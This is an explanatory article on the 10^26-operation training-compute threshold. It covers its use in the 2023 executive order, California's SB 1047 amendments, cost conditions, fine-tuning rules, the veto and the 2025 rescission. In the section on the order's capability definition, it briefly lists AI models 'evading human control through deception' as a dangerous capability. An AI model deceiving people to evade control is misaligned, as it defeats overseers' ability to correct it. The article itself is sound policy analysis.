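# The 10^26 operations threshold in US state frontier AI laws after the federal rescission

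## What 10^26 operations measures and how the 2023 order used it

Under the 10^26 threshold used in US regulation of artificial intelligence, a model counts as covered, or as "frontier", if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train it. The number entered federal policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Department of Commerce to require companies to report on models above the threshold. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since put the same number into their own statutes.

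### Operations and training compute

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The 2023 order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines two kinds: integer operations, which involve only whole numbers, and floating-point operations (FLOP), which involve numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. Both definitions cover "any mathematical operation or assignment", and neither accounts for precision, so multiplying two short, rough numbers counts the same as multiplying two long, exact ones.

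Training a model is this kind of arithmetic on an enormous scale. A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use "training compute" for the total number of operations this process takes. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, suggests picturing compute as roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

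The threshold counts total operations, not operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers, which can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In a week, it would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take around 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 chips running continuously at full speed for a year. Press coverage of the order often mistook the total for a speed. Both CIO Dive and an Associated Press story on KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, gave the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed at which a machine would finish a threshold-sized training run in one second.

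For language models there is a standard shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes its guess, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Going back through the model to work out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and Heim and Koessler note that no standardized method of measurement exists. They don't think the details matter much, because the compute behind the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year.

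The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta could have used two and a half times as much text and still stayed below the 10^26 threshold.

By the same formula, a dense model with one trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens (10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12)). A dense model uses every parameter on every token. Many models instead use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the formula counts only the active parameters. A one-trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so total parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model reaches it.

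The rules for what counts toward the total are less settled. Developers usually start with one very large run, called pre-training, and then train the model further to follow instructions or handle particular tasks. Heim and Koessler would count only the pre-training. Further training usually added about 1 percent to the compute of the models they looked at, and rarely more than 14 percent, and companies repeat it for each new version, so recounting each time would be a heavy burden. But this small amount of extra compute can improve a model as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by 5 to 20 would. A recital of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, also counts fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data. Section 4.2(b) of the 2023 order doesn't specify what to count, and refers only to a model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the figure.

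### Why regulators counted compute

Testing is the direct way to find out what a model can do, but a regulator who wants to act before the model exists has nothing to test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), an influential policy paper, acknowledged that there was no rigorous method for telling in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. Compute was the available substitute, and the case for it rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error, or "loss", falls in a regular way as developers use more compute in training. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks, and models that perform better tend to have more scope for harm. A company also knows roughly how much compute a large run will use before starting it, because the run ties up thousands of chips for a long time and has to be budgeted.

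So the argument has three links, from compute to loss, from loss to ability and from ability to risk, and Heim and Koessler grant that all three are imperfect. Loss can decline smoothly while a particular ability appears to jump, and on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. How much harm an ability does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that it should serve only as a first filter to select models for a closer look. They think the precautions a developer has to take should then depend mostly on tests of the finished model.

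Compute was attractive partly for practical reasons. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold normally ends up with a weaker model, which discourages evasion. And because compute is expensive, the threshold spares universities and small firms without an explicit exemption. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. A year later, Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million, using what they called an optimistic rental price for chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also used a figure of around $100 million in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), and thought very few US companies had spent that much on a single run. The protection for smaller developers weakens over time. Heim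 and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, so each year the threshold comes within reach of less wealthy developers.

Critics questioned the use of compute as a measure. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using it as a proxy for risk, the Associated Press reported. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the AP that the metric was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) describes 10^26 as arbitrary and argues that compute ceilings may not match the models people worry about.

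Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated part of this. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so models just under a fixed threshold become more capable every year. They also pointed out that someone could take a freely published model below the threshold and train it further until it crossed it.

How serious these objections are depends on what the threshold triggers. A crude proxy is hard to defend if it decides whether a company may release a model. If it triggers a report, false alarms are tolerable, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. Misses are harder to excuse, because a dangerous model trained on less compute falls outside the rule, and examining the models above the threshold more closely won't catch it.

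### Section 4.2 of the order

The 2023 order covered subjects from workers' interests and civil rights to the government's own use of AI, but the 10^26 figure belongs to its reporting rules, in section 4.2. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties under the Defense Production Act. Companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to do so, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (its trained parameters), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

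Section 4.2(b) settled which models and clusters these duties covered for the time being:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines sit in a single data center and are linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second

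The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, is one-thousandth of the general one. Biological sequence data includes DNA sequences and the amino acid sequences of proteins, and the concern was that a model trained on such data might help someone design a pathogen or toxin. Heim and Koessler's cost estimate, scaled down to 10^23 operations, comes to about $70,000, which an ordinary university laboratory could afford. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the rule made sense, because researchers had not established scaling laws for specialized biological tools and data quality matters far more for those tools than for general models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by a research group that tracks the computing used for AI models, pointed to potential gaps in the rule's coverage. The order also doesn't define "primarily", so it was unclear how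 to classify a model trained on both text and protein sequences.

The cluster figure is a speed, so "per second" is correct here. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same work would take about a month. Reaching the cluster threshold would take about 320,000 A100 chips in one building, counted at their maximum 16-bit speed.

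The order also used the 10^26 figure in section 4.2(c), which directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report large training runs by their foreign customers. The requirement would apply only if a model both took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster of the size just described.

All of these numbers were temporary. The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, define the technical conditions, and update them "as needed on a regular basis". The figures in section 4.2(b) applied only "until such technical conditions are defined", and section 4.2(c) had a similar clause for its figures. Section 4.2(b) set no deadline for the definition.

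The text also doesn't specify whether the number should go up or down, and supporters of compute thresholds disagreed about that. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that would fall by formula as newer models did better on standard tests, to account for better algorithms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold meant to rise so that it continues to affect only a small number of frontier systems. Heim and Koessler saw better algorithms as a reason to lower the number, and cheaper computing as a reason to raise it. They thought evidence that the models already above the line are fairly safe would be another reason to raise it.

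### The order's other definition

The order also contained a different test in Section 3(k), which defines a "dual-use foundation model" by what it can do. Such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Examples of these tasks include substantially helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards for users.

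The two tests could easily give different results. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have met the interim condition even if it was useless to any weapon-maker. A model that was very good at finding software vulnerabilities might have fitted section 3(k) exactly, but if it was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have fallen below the condition for reporting. The requirement was aimed at capability, and on the day of the signing a senior administration official told reporters that it "only applies above a threshold of capability", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. But the working test in section 4.2(b) was a count of operations, because a company can apply that before it has a model to examine.

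The order's wording is also slightly inconsistent. Section 4.2(a) covers ongoing and planned training, while 4.2(b) describes a model that "was trained" with the given amount of compute. Heim and Koessler read the two together as requiring notice of planned and ongoing work on models that exceed the threshold, which seems to be the only reading under which the government would have learned anything early.

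### Where the number came from

Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^26, and the White House does not appear to have published a derivation. The number, or one close to it, had already appeared in several papers and in testimony in the months before the order.

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on April 19, 2023, Jason Matheny, the president of the research organization RAND, proposed much of the order's reporting system (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models, with example thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters. The 10^27 figure uses a different unit from the order's 10^26 operations. If "bit operations" means operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, then for 16-bit arithmetic the figure equals about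 6 × 10^25 operations, a little under the order's threshold. Matheny did not define the unit, so this conversion is a guess.

The exact figure appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that they had no definite recommendation and offered 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold. A page later they used it as an example of a level below which developers could have a blanket exemption. They gave the cost of that much computation but did not derive the figure from evidence about what a model of that size could do. No broadly capable model up to then seemed to them to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which is at least a reason for setting a threshold above the models of the day.

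On September 19, six weeks before the order, a second RAND witness, Jeff Alstott, testified to the Senate. He had earlier worked on technology policy at the White House. His testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), proposed mandatory security procedures for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before", and an independent assessment of whether such models threatened national security. It also proposed reporting for clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, a far lower threshold than the order adopted for clusters.

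Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested a lower threshold, starting at the compute used for models already in service, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Based on outside estimates for those two models, that threshold would have been between 4 and 25 times lower than 10^26 operations.

RAND's part in the order later became a political issue. Senator Ted Cruz, a critic of the order, complained in a letter to Matheny, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting it, particularly section 4. The letter cites Matheny's acknowledgment that RAND had helped the White House, and a RAND spokesperson's narrower account that the organization had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The number may have come from RAND, but neither account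 establishes that. Anyone looking for a round power of ten a few times above the largest known model in 2023 would have chosen 10^26.

### Models near the line at the time

No known model was above 10^26 when Biden signed the order. The administration official on the press call said, "My understanding is that it will not catch any systems currently on the market." The official described the measure as forward-looking and meant for the next generation of models, which is the closest thing to an official rationale for the number.

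Outside estimates also put the models of the time below the threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* collects figures of about 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, a little over a fifth of the threshold, and 3.9 × 10^24 for Claude 2. The estimate for Google's Gemini 1.5, which came out a few months after the order, is 5.0 × 10^25. Most companies did not disclose their compute, so the figures for closed models could be far off, but the GPT-4 estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than four for the model to have crossed the threshold. As late as July 2024, Heim and Koessler found no model that a developer had officially reported above the general threshold. They cite an estimate that one biological model had by then passed the lower 10^23 threshold.

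The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, which did cover existing models, probably including GPT-4. Clark expected it to affect many more companies than its drafters had anticipated, since plenty of firms could spend $10 million on a training run. Heim and Koessler distinguish between regulating models at the frontier and regulating only those beyond it, and in October 2023 the US had chosen the second. Without an update, the US threshold could not stay beyond the frontier for long, because training compute was growing fourfold a year and GPT-4 was only a little over one year's growth below 10^26. Developers have since crossed that threshold.

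## California's SB 1047 in 2024: the number enters a state bill and gains a cost condition

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7, 2024, a little over three months after Biden signed the 2023 order. Wiener took the 10^26 figure from the order and attached much heavier duties to it. Before starting to train a "covered model" (the bill's term for a model subject to its rules), the final text required a developer to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The bill prohibited releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could sue over violations. The wording of the definition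 mattered much more than it had in the order, because SB 1047 would have brought a compliance program, outside audits and possible liability, while the order had only required reports.

That wording changed several times. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September 2024. The main changes to the definition were these:

| Version (2024) | Which models counted as covered | Fine-tuned copies |
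|---|---|---|
| February 7 | over 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance or general capability | no separate limit |
| April 16 | over 10^26 operations, or enough compute to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024 | no separate limit |
| June 5 | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute | no longer a mere copy above 25 percent of the original's training compute |
| June 20 | the same, with a state body setting the compute figure from 2027 | a new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations |
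| August (final) | the same | a new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost over $10 million |

### Over 10^26 operations, or equally capable

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on the benchmarks (standard tests) used for leading models, and models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. Read literally, the phrase "in 2024" required the training to happen that year, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would have qualified only through its performance. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, the words were left over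 from drafting and Wiener had agreed to remove them.

By April 16 the bill had a slightly different title and a clearer definition. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the year. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

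This capability clause addressed the problem of improving algorithms, which Anderljung and colleagues had raised in 2023. Because the clause used 2024 as its point of comparison, the effective threshold fell over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every year, a developer could match a 10^26 model from 2024 with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026, and the clause would cover both models. It referred to expected rather than measured performance because the first duties applied before training, when there was no model to test.

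Wiener also gave a reason for the number, which the White House had not done. In a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced, Wiener argued that a model above 10^26 operations would be larger than any trained so far, since the largest had used about 10^25. Wiener added that safety tests had found warning signs in existing models but no hazardous capabilities, and that nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation without testing. This is a decent argument for testing the next generation of models, but it doesn't show that the danger starts at 10^26 operations rather than at, say, 3 × 10^25, which would also have been more than any earlier model had used.

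A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, because it would burden safe large models and miss dangerous small ones. The coalition also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and complained that nobody could tell what the capability clause meant in practice. The committee largely agreed that the clause was unclear, and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as common. No developer was known at the time to have trained a model above 10^26 operations, so the clause also required companies to compare a planned model with a hypothetical one.

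The early versions defined covered models broadly, but in principle a developer could skip most of the duties if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or would come close to having, a hazardous capability. The bill first called this a "positive safety determination", and the April text renamed it a "limited duty exemption". One way to qualify was to show that the model would perform worse than an uncovered model that plainly had no such capability. The Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, because the company had to make the determination before training and could hardly test a model it had not trained.

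### From "or" to "and"

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May with the capability clause still in it. On June 5, with the bill in the Assembly, Wiener removed the clause. Under the California Legislature's text of that date, a model is covered only if training it takes more than 10^26 operations and that much compute would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's summary from the day after the bill's introduction in February, described a system at the 10^26 threshold as one that would cost over $100 million to train. In June, that cost became a legal condition separate from the compute threshold.

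Wiener added the cost condition to reassure smaller companies. He announced the change at a town hall shortly before the amendment, saying, "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's news report *Wiener*. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the same audience that the target was an extraordinarily small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. After the amendment, Wiener described the bill as focused on "the well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. A dollar figure is easier to understand than 10^26 operations, so a startup without $100 million for a single training run can easily tell that the bill would not cover it.

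The cost condition uses the market price of cloud computing, so a company that owns its chips or has negotiated a discount can't bring its model under the cost threshold by citing its own lower costs. The June 5 text uses the price "at the time of training", which is vague for a run that lasts months. Later versions use the price at the start of training. The developer calculates the cost and must do so reasonably. The final bill also caps penalties at a share of this market value, 10 percent for a first violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the cost threshold, those caps are about $10 million and $30 million.

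No version of the bill had "or" between the operations and the dollars. The earlier "or" joined the operations to a level of capability. But the choice of conjunction has a large effect on any rule with two numbers in it, and it is easiest to see as a formula. If C is a model's training compute and p is the market price of one operation, the June definition covers the model when

C > 10^26 and p × C > $100 million

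which is the same as requiring C to exceed the larger of 10^26 and $100 million ÷ p. With "or", C would only have to exceed the smaller of the two. As computing gets cheaper, p falls and $100 million ÷ p grows. Under "or", the threshold could never rise above 10^26 operations. Under "and", it can never fall below 10^26, and once $100 million buys more than that, the threshold starts to climb.

### What 10^26 operations cost

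When that would happen depends on the price of the chips. The Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, has a maximum speed of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable figure. At that speed:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours
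- at $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million
- the cost falls below $100 million when the price drops below about $1.44 per chip-hour

Meta's figures for the largest Llama 3.1 model provide a check on the assumed speed. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for a run of about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million chip-hours and cost $162 million at $2 an hour. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million corresponds to roughly $1 an hour at the faster assumed speed. So in mid-2024 the compute and cost conditions were close to each other, and small changes in the assumptions determined which was harder to meet.

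The table shows the compute that $100 million buys at different H100 prices, and where the threshold would lie under each conjunction.

| Price per H100-hour | Operations for $100 million | Threshold with "and" | Threshold with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $2.00 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $0.50 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

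Newer chips do more work per hour but also cost more to rent. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a maximum 16-bit speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. If 40 percent of that is useful, 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours, and the run costs less than $100 million if a B200 rents for less than about $3.24 an hour. At $3 an hour the run costs $93 million, at $4 it costs $123 million and at $6 it costs $185 million. B200 rental prices have varied widely by cloud provider and contract length, so a developer with a long contract could pay less than $100 million for a run that would cost more than that at the average market price.

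The bill did not specify which chips' prices to average. A run of just over 10^26 operations would cost $139 million on H100s at $2 an hour and $93 million on B200s at $3, and a developer could argue for either figure. The bill, like the 2023 order, also did not account for the precision of the arithmetic. Both chips can run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, which at best halves the cost of each operation, and some developers now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers. A run of 10^26 operations on B200s at $4 an hour would then cost about $62 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered it.

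### A threshold that rises as chips get cheaper

In March 2024, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, which projected that the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. That is a fivefold drop in five years, or a halving every two years and two months, close to the rate that Heim and Koessler cite for AI chips. Legislators had this forecast, since the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the paper a few weeks later, though on another point.

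If the cost fell at a steady rate between Scharre's two figures, it would drop below $100 million in 2025 and reach about $81 million in 2026 and $59 million in 2027. By 2029, $100 million would buy about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so the bill's effective threshold would be more than three times the 10^26 written in it. The bill also raised the $100 million each year from 2026 in line with consumer prices, which would have raised the effective threshold slightly faster.

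Later evidence fits the general direction of the forecast, but too little is public to check it closely. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took less than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the run was near 10^26 operations, that cost is well below the roughly $112 million that Scharre's trend implies for 2025. But Anthropic didn't disclose how far below 10^26 the run was, and a company's own spending is not the market price that SB 1047 would have used. Rental prices also depend on demand and can rise for a while even as chips improve, as the range of B200 prices suggests. The threshold would therefore have moved unevenly, and developers would have had to guess where it would be a year ahead.

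The June amendment was therefore a bad trade for people who wanted a strong bill. It replaced a definition that became stricter as algorithms improved with one that became looser as chips improved. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every year, as assumed earlier, and prices follow Scharre's trend, the capability clause would have covered models from about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 2027, while the cost condition would have exempted everything below 1.7 × 10^26. The models in this thirteenfold range would all be at least as capable as a 10^26 model from 2024.

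How much this matters depends on which models are the concern. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, much faster than prices were falling, so the leading companies' runs would have stayed above $100 million by a widening margin. If dangerous capabilities appear first in the most expensive models, the bill would still have applied to their developers, and lawmakers would have had some time before cheaper models caught up. The cost condition would have exempted the followers, who can match last year's capabilities for a fraction of the price. They may also be less careful than the leaders, and a capability already shown to be dangerous is not obviously less of a problem in a cheaper model.

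In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill as "not onerous" partly because it applied only to models costing over $100 million, a figure that only the legislature could change. The committee also acknowledged that the legislature might have to act again if the cost of a 10^26 model fell below $100 million and such models turned out to be broadly capable of critical harms.

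After SB 1047 failed, New York's RAISE Act included a version of its cost condition for a time. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, used a test of the developer's revenue instead.

### How much fine-tuning makes a new model

Developers often publish a model's weights so that others can adapt it, and a law about models has to specify who is responsible for the adapted version. Until June, SB 1047 treated any modified copy of a model as a "derivative" of the original, with an exception only for models trained entirely independently. If a company had doubled the compute that went into a published model, the result would still have counted as a derivative. Developers of open models worried that they would be held responsible for changes they had no part in.

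Under the June 5 text, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative. Two weeks later the privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations. A covered model fine-tuned with at least that much compute became a new covered model, and the company that fine-tuned it became the responsible developer. The committee approved its amendments 8 to 0, according to FastDemocracy, and they entered the bill on June 20. The fine-tuning figure is 3 × 10^25 in both the committee's text and the final one, though some summaries of SB 1047 give it as 10^25.

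For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the change made little difference, since 25 percent of that is 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the percentage rule would have set the fine-tuning threshold at 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed figure. A fixed figure is also easier to apply, because the company doing the fine-tuning doesn't need to know how much compute was used to train the original model.

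The committee acknowledged a deeper problem with any such limit, because it doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across all the modifications that would fall below it. Citing leaked specifications, it put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model with one trillion active parameters on 200,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 operations. A single H100 could do this in less than an hour at the speed assumed above, and 3 × 10^25 is 25 million times larger. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for an enormous range of possible modifications.

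In August Wiener also added a dollar figure to the fine-tuning rule, so that fine-tuning produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Calvin, writing in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, explained that the change was meant to give people working with open models a permanent guarantee. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer, and no agency could change that.

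At 2024 prices, the new $10 million condition did not change who was covered. On H100s at $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, and the hourly price would have had to fall below 48 cents for the condition to exclude anyone. The condition was protection against a later decision to lower the compute figure.

The amendment may also have opened a gap. The final text passed by the California Legislature defines a fine-tuned "derivative" as a copy with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so the original developer's duties would not clearly extend to the kind of cheap modification that had worried the privacy committee. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and a court might well have read the clause differently.

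### The figures that the state could change

Unlike the 2023 order, SB 1047 set a deadline for replacing its first thresholds. Under the June amendments, a new Frontier Model Division would have set the compute figures from 2027. In August Wiener dropped the division and gave the task to the existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve its regulations. The bill required the agency to issue new figures for both initial training and fine-tuning by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* uses "may" for this duty, but the bill uses "shall". If the agency missed the deadline, the first thresholds of 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 would have stayed in force until it acted.

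In choosing the figures, the agency had to consider how much compute had been used to train models identified as likely to cause critical harm, what thresholds federal rules used, and the views of companies, academics and open-source developers. The privacy committee expected that the number might need to rise or fall. It would be too high if models of 10^25 operations became capable of critical harm. It might be too low if 10^26 models proved harmless and became common while other models reached 10^28 or 10^29 operations, because a regulator that had to examine them all would have no time for the dangerous ones.

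The agency could not change the $100 million or $10 million figures, however, so it could narrow the law's coverage more easily than widen it. A model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, so lowering the compute threshold would have brought in new models only if they also cost more than $100 million. On Scharre's trend, $100 million would buy about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 2027, the first year of the new figures, so cutting the compute threshold to 10^25 then would have changed nothing for newly trained models. The agency could have made the law cover fewer of them by raising the threshold above 1.7 × 10^26, but if smaller models turned out to be dangerous, it would have had to go back to the legislature. It had more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold, because $10 million would buy about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, a little over half the existing figure.

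SB 1047 also copied the order's threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second, but left out the requirement that the machines sit in a single data center. The order had required operators to report their clusters to the government. The bill instead required them to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut the work down. The annual updates did not cover the cluster threshold, so it would have stayed at 10^20 until the legislature changed it.

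### The veto and the small-model argument

The Assembly passed the final bill on August 28 and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom treated the threshold as the central issue and asked whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations needed to develop them or to look at a system's actual risks. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might "emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

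Newsom also thought the bill was too strict on large models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he criticized SB 1047 in his veto message for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that the bill instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made the same two complaints in April.

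Newsom was factually right about small models. The 2023 order set a separate, lower threshold because of specialized biological models, and Wiener's bill left that threshold out. Even the old capability clause would not have covered such models, because it compared models on general benchmarks, where a model that only designs proteins would score badly.

The argument is weaker as a reason for a veto. If a law misses some dangerous models, the usual remedy is to extend it or pass another one. The veto left small models as unregulated as before and blocked the proposed duties on large ones. Extending SB 1047 to small models would also have put its duties on startups and university laboratories, which the cost condition was meant to spare. The industry groups that complained about the gap were unlikely to support closing it that way. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark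 AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, focused on the large companies and called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations".

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Newsom's preference for judging systems by how people use them. Mowshowitz argued that if developers are free to build unsafe systems, rules about their use can't be enforced on the users, let alone on the systems themselves, so precautions have to come during development. Kagan had made a similar point at the town hall, where Transformer reported the example of a terrorist group that wants to use a powerful model to cause a catastrophe. That is already illegal, but the law won't stop the group. This is a good reply to Newsom for large general models, because their developers can test them for such uses before anyone else gets access. It also applies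 to small biological models, but a rule for their developers would need a trigger other than 10^26 operations and $100 million, and SB 1047 didn't have one.

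## The rescission of January 2025 and the review of compute thresholds

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda for revocation. The AI order is the 59th, identified only by its number, date and title. The opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but doesn't mention AI. Compute thresholds appear nowhere in the text, so the rescission is not evidence that the new administration judged the 10^26 figure too high or too low.

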